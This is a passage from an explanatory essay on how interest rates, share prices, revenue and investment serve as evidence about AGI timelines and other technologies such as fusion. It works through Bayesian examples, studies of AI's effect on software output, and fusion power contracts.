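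The 30-year real rate rose by about 1.4 points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. If AI caused all of that rise, the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be somewhat above 20% under Chow and colleagues' model. If AI caused only a fifth of it, or about 0.3 points, the chance would be below 10%.

Even those figures are generous, because AI can raise interest rates without anybody expecting explosive growth. A company that borrows to build a data centre competes with other borrowers for the same savings, whatever the data centre later produces. Someone who bet at the end of 2022 that rates would rise was right, but possibly for reasons unrelated to AGI.

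A real interest rate of 3% is still far below what the model predicts if savers think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Either savers think it is less likely than that, or their expectations do not affect interest rates in the way the model assumes.

### Why share prices are harder to read

It may seem more natural to look at the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers. Chow and colleagues give four reasons against using them to forecast AGI:

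- Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, so a high price can reflect only hopes of aligned AI.
- A company that builds aligned AI may not keep the profits, because a government might seize them.
- The company that succeeds may not have shares that the public can buy.
- Faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

The last effect can be large enough to lower share prices. If a company will earn $5 a share every year for ever, and investors discount future income at 5%, a share is worth $5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. If AI doubles the earnings to $10 but raises the discount rate to 12%, the share is worth $10 ÷ 0.12, or about $83.

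A reader of the version Chow and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum defended chipmakers' shares as a signal and proposed comparing them with other shares, since a higher discount rate should affect both. Most large chipmakers are publicly traded, and almost any route to AGI would need their products. Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year, roughly the return Chow and colleagues had calculated for their most aggressive bet on interest rates.

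This comparison removes much of the fourth problem, but Nvidia could have risen that much because investors expected a large market for ordinary AI. Nobody can observe what its shares would cost if investors had ruled out AGI. Share prices can show that investors expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI is near.

### When real growth looks like a bubble

People who distrust the AI boom often call it a bubble, meaning that investors are buying shares only because they expect to sell them for more. Share prices normally move roughly at random, but in a bubble each rise leads to a larger one. The most widely used statistical check for this pattern is the PSY test, named after the economists Phillips, Shi and Yu.

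*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a useful new technology can produce the same pattern. Suppose investors know that AI will raise a company's profits ten years from now. At the paper's discount rate, those extra profits become worth about 3% more each year as they get closer. A pure bubble in the same model also grows by about 3% a year, so a test that uses only the price can easily mistake one for the other.

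A test for bubbles is supposed to report one by mistake only 5% of the time. In simulations of an economy with a new technology and no speculation, it reported a bubble 93% of the time when applied to share prices with the long-run trend removed, and 100% of the time when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

A positive result is therefore very weak evidence of a bubble. By the likelihood-ratio rule, it would multiply the odds of a bubble by only 1/0.93, or about 1.08, even if the test never missed a real one. Someone who thought a bubble was 50% likely should raise that estimate to about 52%.

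To correct this, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the price could be explained by productivity, spending on information technology and patents, and tested only the remainder. For the dot-com boom, the ordinary test detected a bubble in May 1996 and another from November 1999 to March 2000. The corrected test detected only one, from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the crash. It detected no bubble in the AI boom of 2020–2025, although there were some signs of one in Tesla and Apple shares.

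The AI result is weaker evidence than the dot-com one. A bubble can lead companies to buy more computers and file more patents, and the corrected test would then treat part of the bubble as real growth. So when the test still finds a bubble, we can be fairly confident in that result, but when it finds none, there may still be one. Chen and colleagues make the same point.

### Whether investment counts in only one direction

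Some people who doubt that AGI is near think a lack of investment would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but heavy investment is not evidence for it. They compare investment to chess ability. A computer that could not play chess would clearly be far from AGI, yet IBM's Deep Blue played it very well in the 1990s, and AGI did not follow soon afterwards.

We can check this with the rule for missing demand, where d is now the chance of heavy investment if AGI is near and f is the chance of it if AGI is not near. A lack of investment is evidence against AGI being near only if d is larger than f. But then d/f is more than 1, so heavy investment must be evidence that AGI is near.

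It can, however, count for much less when d and f are both high, as in the first two rows of the table.

| What we look for (illustrative numbers) | d | f | If absent, 50% becomes | If present, 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that play chess well | 0.99 | 0.6 | 2% | 62% |
| Heavy investment in AI | 0.95 | 0.7 | 14% | 58% |
| Prices that only AGI would justify | 0.3 | 0.02 | 42% | 94% |

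In the second row, f is high because AI could attract a lot of money by helping people write software or answer customers' questions, even if AGI were a century away. The sceptics are therefore largely right about heavy investment.

But they cannot use the stronger half of the argument, because investment in AI is not missing. They can still say that investors are paying for ordinary business software and not for AGI. That claim belongs in the third row of the table, where the asymmetry is reversed. Here d is low because the interest-rate argument has problems. Traders may not profit from the bet, may never have considered it, or may expect AGI to lower interest rates. The absence of AGI-sized prices should then reduce a 50% estimate only to 42%.

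Such prices would be strong evidence if they did appear, though perhaps not as strong as the table suggests. A mania could also produce them, and if the chance of that were 10% instead of 2%, they would raise a 50% estimate only to 75%.

Investors may also be more optimistic than interest rates imply. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter concluded that large US technology companies' spending on AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth for the whole economy, with much uncertainty. These companies know more about AI than the average saver, but they also have more reason to spend heavily on a small chance of success, since a company that stays out could lose its existing business to a rival.

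## What sales have and have not shown about artificial intelligence

Customers, unlike investors, pay for what AI can do for them now. Some firms have bought AI since about 1980, when the most successful kind was the *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules its programmers collected from human specialists. Since then people have several times drawn confident conclusions from AI's sales or lack of sales, and we can check whether they were right.

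### Expert systems and early neural networks

The computer-maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, the best-known expert system, in 1980. Customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and XCON checked that the parts would work together and that none were missing. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

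Then the market collapsed. Many firms had bought expensive computers designed to run AI programs, but from about 1987 ordinary desktop machines could do the same work for less. The rules in expert systems were also expensive to maintain. Digital's engineers had to change about half of XCON's rules every year as the company's products changed. Expert systems also usually failed in situations their rules did not cover.

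Anyone who applied the market-demand test in 1985 would have concluded that AI was real. They would have been right about XCON, because Digital could easily see whether its orders arrived complete. But some enthusiasts expected that programs with enough rules would eventually have common sense, and XCON's savings were almost no evidence for that. A sceptic who applied the test in the early 1990s would have concluded that AI was not real, although the collapse was mostly due to the cost and narrowness of one kind of program.

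Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, had few customers at the time. A neural network contains many simple units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Researchers had known a good way to make these adjustments since 1986. The main commercial success of the next 25 years was reading handwriting. Yann LeCun, who developed such a network at Bell Labs, has estimated that by the late 1990s systems based on it read more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

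In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. The network got 15% wrong, compared with 26% for the next best entry. The basic method was old, but researchers in 1986 had lacked two complementary technologies: a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and graphics chips fast enough to train a network on them.

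The time past technologies took to find buyers suggests that 20 years without any should lower the estimated probability that a technology is real from 50% to about 37%. A sceptic who applied this rule to neural networks in 2006, overlooking the cheque readers that used them, would have become slightly less confident in a technology that was real. Someone who knew about the cheque readers would have had good evidence that neural networks worked, but little reason to expect their later achievements.

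### Gary Marcus and the missing revenue of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023) that the revenue from generative AI, which produces text, code or images, "isn't there yet, and might never come". Investors were valuing AI companies as if their markets would be worth trillions of dollars, while the industry's revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Marcus accepted that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called this "mighty speculative".

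Marcus also based his argument on the models' errors. He expected programmers to keep paying, because they could find and correct a model's mistakes. He thought other customers would become discouraged, as a lawyer had after a judge reprimanded him for relying on ChatGPT's legal research. Models often produced false information, which researchers call *hallucination*, and Marcus had been complaining about such errors for 22 years without seeing a solution. He argued that if nobody could fix them, generative AI probably would not earn a trillion dollars a year, and that it would then probably have less impact than people expected.

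The first half of this argument is that a technical flaw would lead to low revenue, and only the second half uses the market-demand test. The flaw was real, but it did not deter customers as much as Marcus feared. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, together took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year at that rate. If the whole industry's revenue in 2023 was between $200 million and $900 million, these two companies now earn 120 to 540 times as much.

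Most of the growth that Marcus called speculative has happened within about three years. His more specific prediction, that generative AI will not earn a trillion dollars a year unless somebody fixes hallucination, has not failed yet. He was also right that programmers would be good customers, but he thought that coding and quick marketing copy were nowhere near enough to justify the valuations of the day. Investors then valued OpenAI at $29 billion, which is less than the company now earns in annual revenue at its current rate.

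Low revenue was weak evidence in 2023 because the product was only nine months old, and even a useful technology would often have little revenue that early. Marcus's doubts therefore depended almost entirely on whether he was right about the technical problems.

### Dwarkesh Patel's missing trillions

By the end of 2025 AI had many paying customers, and the debate had moved to how much they paid. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked why AI companies were not earning trillions if their models were close to AGI, which he defined as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Knowledge workers, who include programmers, lawyers and accountants, together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel argued that firms would gladly spend trillions on an AI that could replace them, and that the low revenue therefore showed that the models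 "are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers".

Patel applied the market-demand test but drew a more careful conclusion, inferring only that nobody had built AGI yet. He expected it within a decade or two.

His explanation was that the models could not learn on the job. He described a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the next small task would need another round of training. A person can learn each such task from a little explanation and experience, and most jobs contain hundreds of them.

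Patel thought the AI companies' spending supported his view. They were paying experts to write examples that taught models to use Excel or a web browser. If the companies expected to have a model that could learn such skills for itself within a few years, they would also expect most of this work to become pointless soon. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because a company that expected AGI in three years would still want to sell something in the meantime, and teaching a model a skill once is cheaper than having every customer do it.

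Patel also exaggerated in writing that the companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too low by a factor of 10,000. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI took in about $3.8 billion, calculated from the growth rate in 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Bloomberg. At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $21 billion a year. Wages 10,000 times as large would come to $210 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

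If "tens of trillions" means between $10 trillion and $50 trillion, wages were 480 to 2,400 times the two companies' revenue, or about three orders of magnitude more. The least that Patel's argument requires, $1 trillion, was less than 50 times their revenue. Both gaps are large enough to support his conclusion that AGI was not on sale in 2025.

### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Patel rejected the usual reply, that organisations take years to adopt any new technology, as American factories did with electric power. He called it "cope", a comforting excuse. Borrowing an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he pointed out that firms put skilled immigrants to work immediately, without reorganising first. An AI as capable as those immigrants should be even easier to employ. It could read all of a firm's files in minutes, and a firm that had tried one copy would know how the next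 would perform, which it can't be sure of with a human recruit.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argues in his 2025 essay *Making AI Work* that employees can gain a lot from AI without their employers gaining much. Many workers hide their use of it because they fear punishment or expect the firm to respond by cutting jobs. Managers then cannot learn from them, and the firm keeps organising its work as though AI did not exist.

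The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy through people and institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend the argument to more capable models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but each new drug must still go through years of clinical trials.

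Patel's comparison to immigrants is a convincing answer to Mollick, but only for an AI that could do everything a person can. Such an AI would fit into an office as another competent accountant does, without anyone having to redesign the office. The comparison is less convincing as an answer to the example of drug trials, because even a firm staffed by brilliant immigrants has to wait to see whether patients recover.

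The models of 2025 were also very unlike an immigrant, because they could do some parts of a job extremely well and failed at others. A firm therefore had to work out which parts to hand over and who would check the results. Slow adoption and missing capabilities are partly the same problem here, since the gaps in what a model can do force the firm to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

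The two explanations predict different patterns of sales. If Patel is right, a more capable model should attract much more spending within months, whereas if organisations are the main obstacle, revenue should rise slowly however good the models become.

### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which attributes the growth to new models, lower prices and AI agents that automate customers' work. The table compares the two companies' revenue with knowledge workers' wages of $10 trillion to $50 trillion a year.

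| Third quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both, at that rate for a year | Wages are larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.8 billion | $21 billion | 480 to 2,400 |
| 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | $108 billion | 93 to 460 |

Anthropic's revenue alone is $68 billion a year, or between 0.14% and 0.7% of those wages. Patel had expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without being AGI. The two companies' combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in 2026.

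This growth supports Patel's view that customers respond quickly to better models, because few of the firms that multiplied their spending on AI can have completely reorganised themselves within a year. But $108 billion is only about a ninth of $1 trillion, so by his test AGI is still not on sale.

Growth has also become less steady. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's *run rate*, its recent revenue extended over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. This was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. Some early testers of OpenAI's new model disliked it, and one recommended an Anthropic model for coding instead. When customers leave one AI company for another, we can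 learn about the first company's product from its sales, but very little about AI.

These figures are imprecise. A company can calculate a run rate from a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini which period it uses. The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud-computing partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

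A larger problem is that customers may be paying less for AI than it costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, more than its revenue, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Investors are covering the difference, so some of the demand for its products depends on them. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, even though its expenses included the cost of developing future models and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

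Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because it depends on the price. If an AI could do everything a worker on $60,000 a year does, a sole seller could charge almost $60,000 a year for it. If several companies sold equally good models, competition might push the price down to the cost of running one, perhaps $600. AI could then do a tenth of all knowledge work, worth perhaps $3 trillion in wages, and bring in only $30 billion, which is less than Anthropic and OpenAI earn now.

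Prices are falling, and cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But prices have probably fallen much less than in this example, because AI companies are short of chips, and a seller that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices that far. Anthropic says that computing power on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term deals.

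A shortage of chips would limit sales of AGI too, which weakens Patel's argument. If the world's chips could run only five million AGI workers at first, and each brought in $60,000 a year, their total revenue would be $300 billion a year. So AGI would earn trillions quickly only if its makers had enough chips to run it on a huge scale and competition did not drive its price far down. The lack of trillions in revenue is still good evidence that nobody is selling AGI, but it is less conclusive than Patel suggested.

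### More code, but not much more software

Firms might buy AI because it is fashionable or because their rivals have it, so some sceptics look at what the buyers produce. The programmer Mike Judge did this in *Where's the Shovelware?*, a September 2025 essay whose title refers to low-quality software produced in bulk. AI companies and enthusiastic users were claiming that AI made programmers several times as productive. Judge reasoned that, if so, far more new apps, games and websites should be appearing. He charted new releases in several markets and found no such increase.

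Judge had also tested himself, tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI. He took about 21% longer with AI, although he had done too few tasks to rule out chance. He had believed AI was making him faster.

His charts were good evidence against the boldest claims. Suppose a visible surge in new software by September 2025 had a 90% chance of happening if AI had made typical programmers ten times as productive, and a 20% chance if it had made them only 20% more productive. Flat charts would then reduce the odds of the bold claim relative to the modest one to one-eighth of what they were (0.1/0.8). They would be little evidence for or against the modest claim.

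The increase Judge was looking for seems to have been starting as he wrote. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied 100,000 software developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026. A Chinese summary of the paper, 虎嗅网's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), says that from the middle of 2025 new apps appeared noticeably faster in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster in Google's Play Store.

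Developers had used three generations of tools. The first completes a line of code as the programmer types, the second is an agent that works alongside the programmer, and the third is an agent that works alone until it finishes. The table shows the estimated effect of each generation combined with the earlier ones. The final figure for releases is from MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

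| AI tools in use | Coding activity | Software releases |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | +40% | +10% |
| With agents that work alongside the programmer | +140% | +20% |
| With agents that work alone | +180% | +30% |

The effect was smaller at stages closer to the finished product. Developers with the second generation of tools wrote more than eight times as many lines of code as before, but submitted only 65% more sets of changes for approval and released only 20% more software. There were more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app markets the economists examined. Most of the additional apps had hardly any users.

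Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by arguing that AI's coding and people's other work are strong complements. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and get it to customers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero if neither can replace the other and very large if they are interchangeable. The estimate for AI's coding and the human work that follows was 0.25, which is low.

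To see what this means, let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work that follows it, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at the start, a standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

**output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

If coding rises by 180%, C becomes 2.8. With H still at 1, output rises by only 24%, to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%, because the people who check and release it could not keep up. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how AI can nearly triple one part of a job while total output grows much less.

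Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of obstacle inside companies. They used records of 300 million events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and compared firms that had just adopted it with firms that had not yet. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, their programmers took longer to review code, wrote more comments on it and sent a larger share of it back for changes.

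These studies are better evidence than Judge's charts because they follow what happens when particular developers and firms start using AI. They support Kapoor and colleagues' account of what happens after a firm buys the technology. Firms bought AI very quickly, as the revenue figures show, but they have not yet reorganised the rest of their work to take advantage of it.

The app-store result is easier to misread. People have limited time to use apps, so ten times as many good apps might not increase total use much. Firms also write a lot of useful software for their own staff, and it never reaches an app store. If a firm produces the same software with less effort, counts of releases or downloads don't include that gain.

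### Why Patel changed his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that he now expected *superintelligence* by 2030, which he described as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. An important reason for the change was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

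Patel thinks AI research will go the same way, because it also consists largely of well-defined problems whose solutions are easy to check. A researcher with a new training method can run it and measure whether the model improves. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make several years of progress in a single year.

Less than a year earlier, he had rejected this argument, finding it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out how to build AGI without a child's basic learning abilities. AI then solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even though it still lacked those abilities.

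Sales would almost never reveal an AI's mathematical ability, even if it were extraordinary, because hardly anyone pays for proofs. The same is partly true of skill at AI research, because a company with an AI that is good at research may prefer to use it rather than sell it.

Patel does describe demand of this second kind. The 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, each researcher would use $1.75 million over 250 working days. OpenAI could have sold that computing power to customers, so it presumably expected to gain from the research. But OpenAI also benefits when people believe its tools are powerful, and it could be overestimating them itself.

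METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

The main doubt is about the word "well-defined". The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics, rather than answer existing ones. Patel replies that AI companies need new questions much less than mathematicians do, because they care whether a method works, not about the theory behind it. Kapoor and colleagues have started to test this by having AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the first papers. The rejections are a reason to doubt that AI could replace human researchers in 2026, though the same could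 have been said of AI and professional mathematicians quite recently.

Patel still holds his old view of what revenue shows. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, he said AI models were still worse than people at almost everything. A model, he wrote, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". By his estimate, information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks are a small part of that.

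Patel has also changed his mind about how much we can learn about the next few years from today's revenue. Revenue mostly reflects how many ordinary jobs AI can help with now. If he is right, the date of AGI depends much more on how good AI becomes at one unusual job, which only a few thousand people do and most of their employers keep secret.

### Three claims that people confuse

People who argue about whether AI is "real" may be arguing about any of three claims. AI's sales are very good evidence that present models are useful, weak evidence that AGI is near, and almost no evidence that superintelligence is possible at all. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities of seeing sales as large as those of 2026.

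| Claim (illustrative numbers) | Chance of such sales if true | Chance if false | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present models are useful | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| AGI is near | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Superintelligence is possible | 0.5 | 0.45 | 53% |

The first claim is well supported because many of the buyers are hard to fool. A programmer who pays for AI every month can see within minutes whether its code runs and can easily switch to a rival, as some of OpenAI's customers seem to have done. More than 100 million people pay for OpenAI's products, and firms account for about half its revenue. Some of these customers are surely wasting their money. But people who use AI to write software can tell whether it works, whereas the ADE 651 bomb detector sold because its users almost never found out.

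Sales are weaker evidence about whether AGI is near because, like investment, they can be large when it is not, as they were for expert systems. The lack of trillions in revenue is weaker evidence still. If AGI arrives in 2030, there might be a 95% chance that AI companies would not yet earn trillions in 2026, and if AGI is decades away, the chance might be almost 100%. The lack of trillions should then lower a 50% estimate that AGI is near only to about 49%. It is strong evidence that AGI is not here, but people often treat it as equally strong evidence that AGI is not coming soon.

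People who know the revenue figures equally well still disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, and another quarter of sales figures would probably not settle the disagreement. In a debate that Patel introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

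The third claim depends on what kinds of thinking a machine can do and whether anything stops it from exceeding human ability. Machines surpassed people long ago in narrow fields such as chess. Sales in 2026 would be about the same whether or not somebody could build a superintelligence in 2100, so they are little evidence either way.

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven made a different criticism in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025. He compared belief in AGI with a conspiracy theory because it is vague, offers believers a hidden truth and a promise of salvation, and survives every failed prediction when they move the date. He could not complain that nobody was paying, because AI companies were spending enormous sums at the time.

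This is closer to a charge of pseudoscience than to the market-demand test, and heavy spending does not answer it, since homeopathy also makes money. Heaven is right that some claims about AGI are too vague to check. Marcus described AGI as AI "as smart and resourceful as humans if not more so", which leaves much room to disagree about whether it has been achieved. Patel admits to changing his standard. He wrote that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as those of 2025 could automate half of knowledge work. When the 2025 models could not, he concluded that work requires more than he had realised.

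That can be a reasonable response to new evidence, but someone who always responds that way can never be proved wrong. Forecasts with dates and specific tasks are a better answer to Heaven. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone will be able to check these predictions within about a year.

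Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the two companies needed to agree on what would count. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement that required a panel of independent experts to verify any claim to have reached AGI.

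A profit target may be sensible in a contract between a company and its investor, because it sets the point at which the investor has earned enough. Using it to define AGI means assuming that the market-demand test is always right. An AI that could do every job would fail to qualify if competition kept its makers' profits low. A company could also qualify with a product that nobody would call generally intelligent. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly by selling advertisements.

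## Fusion, quantum computing, cryonics and molecular manufacturing under the test

AI already does useful work for paying customers. Fusion power, quantum computing, cryonics and molecular manufacturing are harder to judge, because nobody yet receives what their supporters promise. People spend money on all four, but mostly on research, experimental machines or a promise about the future. The values of d and f used here are illustrative and depend heavily on which claim and which kind of buyer we consider.

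### Fusion

A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy, as in the sun. Unlike with cold fusion, nobody disputes that the reaction happens. The question is whether a fusion power station can produce more electricity than it uses, at a price somebody would pay.

Physicists measure progress in fusion with Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that heats the fuel. According to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the only machine that has passed Q = 1 is the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California. In 2022 its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released about 3. But the lasers drew some 300 megajoules from the grid, so the energy from fusion equaled only about 1% of the electricity they used.

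Gibney (2026) reported in June, in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, that no team had built a reactor that runs continuously or produces surplus energy. Investors have still put almost $10 billion into private fusion firms over the past decade. Nobody has sold any fusion electricity, but several large companies have agreed to buy some.

Microsoft was the first to agree to buy fusion power, signing with the American start-up Helion in 2023. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that Helion must pay penalties if it does not deliver, and that it also has a development deal with the steelmaker Nucor. Helion's rival Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans a 400-megawatt plant called ARC in Virginia. Google agreed in June 2025 to buy half of ARC's output, according to CFS's *Google deal helps propel CFS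 fusion energy onto the grid*. The Italian energy company Eni followed three months later.

| Buyer and seller | Amount | Planned start | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Helion | 50 megawatts | Operations by the end of 2028 | Penalties for non-delivery; price undisclosed |
| Google and CFS | 200 megawatts | Early 2030s | Option to buy from later plants; price undisclosed |
| Eni and CFS | Undisclosed | Early 2030s | Worth more than $1 billion |

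Eni's $1 billion deal is limited evidence about fusion because we cannot work out the price of the electricity. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems books a $1B+ power deal* reports that neither company would tell TechCrunch how much power the deal covers. If Eni bought 50 megawatts for 20 years from a plant that ran 90% of the time, it would pay about $127 per megawatt-hour. If it bought 150 megawatts on the same terms, it would pay about $42.

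A buyer who pays only on delivery risks little by signing. Suppose a contract costs $1 million to negotiate and would be worth $100 million to the buyer if the plant worked. Signing makes sense at any chance of success above 1%. Google and Eni also own shares in CFS, so they gain if their contracts help it to raise money. CFS called the Google deal "a very strong signal that the world wants fusion", which is true, but demand for fusion doesn't show that a fusion plant will work.

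Helion's decision to sign the contract could be stronger evidence than Microsoft's, because a seller that expected to fail would not want to owe penalties. But the companies have not published the size of the penalties. If the penalties were $50 million and the contract helped Helion raise $500 million, its managers might have signed despite serious doubts.

Helion has since become more cautious. It originally expected its Polaris prototype to show *net electricity*, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. In 2026 it changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion" (Neuhauser, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A Helion executive has also ruled out full power from the Microsoft plant in 2028, but said the contract requires the plant at least to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of that year. It is unclear whether that includes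 supplying any electricity.

The dispute over whether Helion can succeed is about physics. Most fusion designs would boil water to drive a turbine. Helion fires two rings of plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) into each other and squeezes them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it should push back on the magnetic field and generate current directly. Helion claims it can recover electricity this way at more than 95% efficiency.

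To see why that matters, suppose each pulse puts 100 units of energy into the plasma, fusion adds F units, and the machine recovers a share η of the total as electricity. It breaks even when η × (100 + F) = 100:

- at η = 0.95, F must be about 5
- at η = 0.85, F must be about 18
- at η = 0.40, roughly what a steam turbine might manage, F must be 150

Helion needs far less fusion than its rivals if its recovery system works as claimed. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, agrees this would be a real advantage. But he told Scientific American that Helion publishes too little for outsiders to assess its progress fully.

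In 2026 the physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion to make up for its losses. A group led by Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the nuclei in its plasma can stay much hotter than the electrons, which is difficult because collisions pass heat between them. Helion replies that its pulses end before the nuclei have time to cool. John Slough, a co-founder who has left the company, thinks the violent collisions in Helion's design will destroy the plasma first. Published measurements from Polaris could settle much of this dispute in a way that another customer could not.

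CFS is building a *tokamak*, a better-understood design that holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Its demonstration machine, SPARC, was about 80% complete in August 2026 (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). At the time, CFS expected to start operating it within months, and it has planned to pass Q = 1 in 2027. SPARC will not generate electricity, but a high Q would be better evidence for ARC than all of its contracts.

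No fusion machine has yet produced surplus electricity, so buyers have not had a working plant to reject. Based on the historical delays for other technologies, 50 years without buyers lowers the estimated chance that a technology is real from 50% to 24%. But those delays mostly began when a device first did its job in a laboratory, as the solar cell did in 1954, and by that standard fusion's wait has not started. The fusion experiments run since the 1950s do show that the engineering is very hard.

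If it is possible to build a fusion plant that supplies surplus electricity, the chance that one would already have paying customers might be 2%, since Carter thinks a pilot plant is feasible in the 2030s. If it is impossible, the chance of apparent sales might be 0.1%. The absence of sales therefore lowers a 50% estimate that such a plant is possible only to 49.5%. Advance contracts might have an 80% chance of existing if fusion can work and a 60% chance if it can't, because data-centre operators badly want clean power. The existence of these contracts should raise the 50% estimate to 57%.

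### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A well-designed program makes the paths to wrong answers cancel out. For a few kinds of problem, such a program should take far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found one that would factor large numbers fast enough to break much of the world's encryption. Governments therefore had a reason to pay for research long before anyone could build a useful machine.

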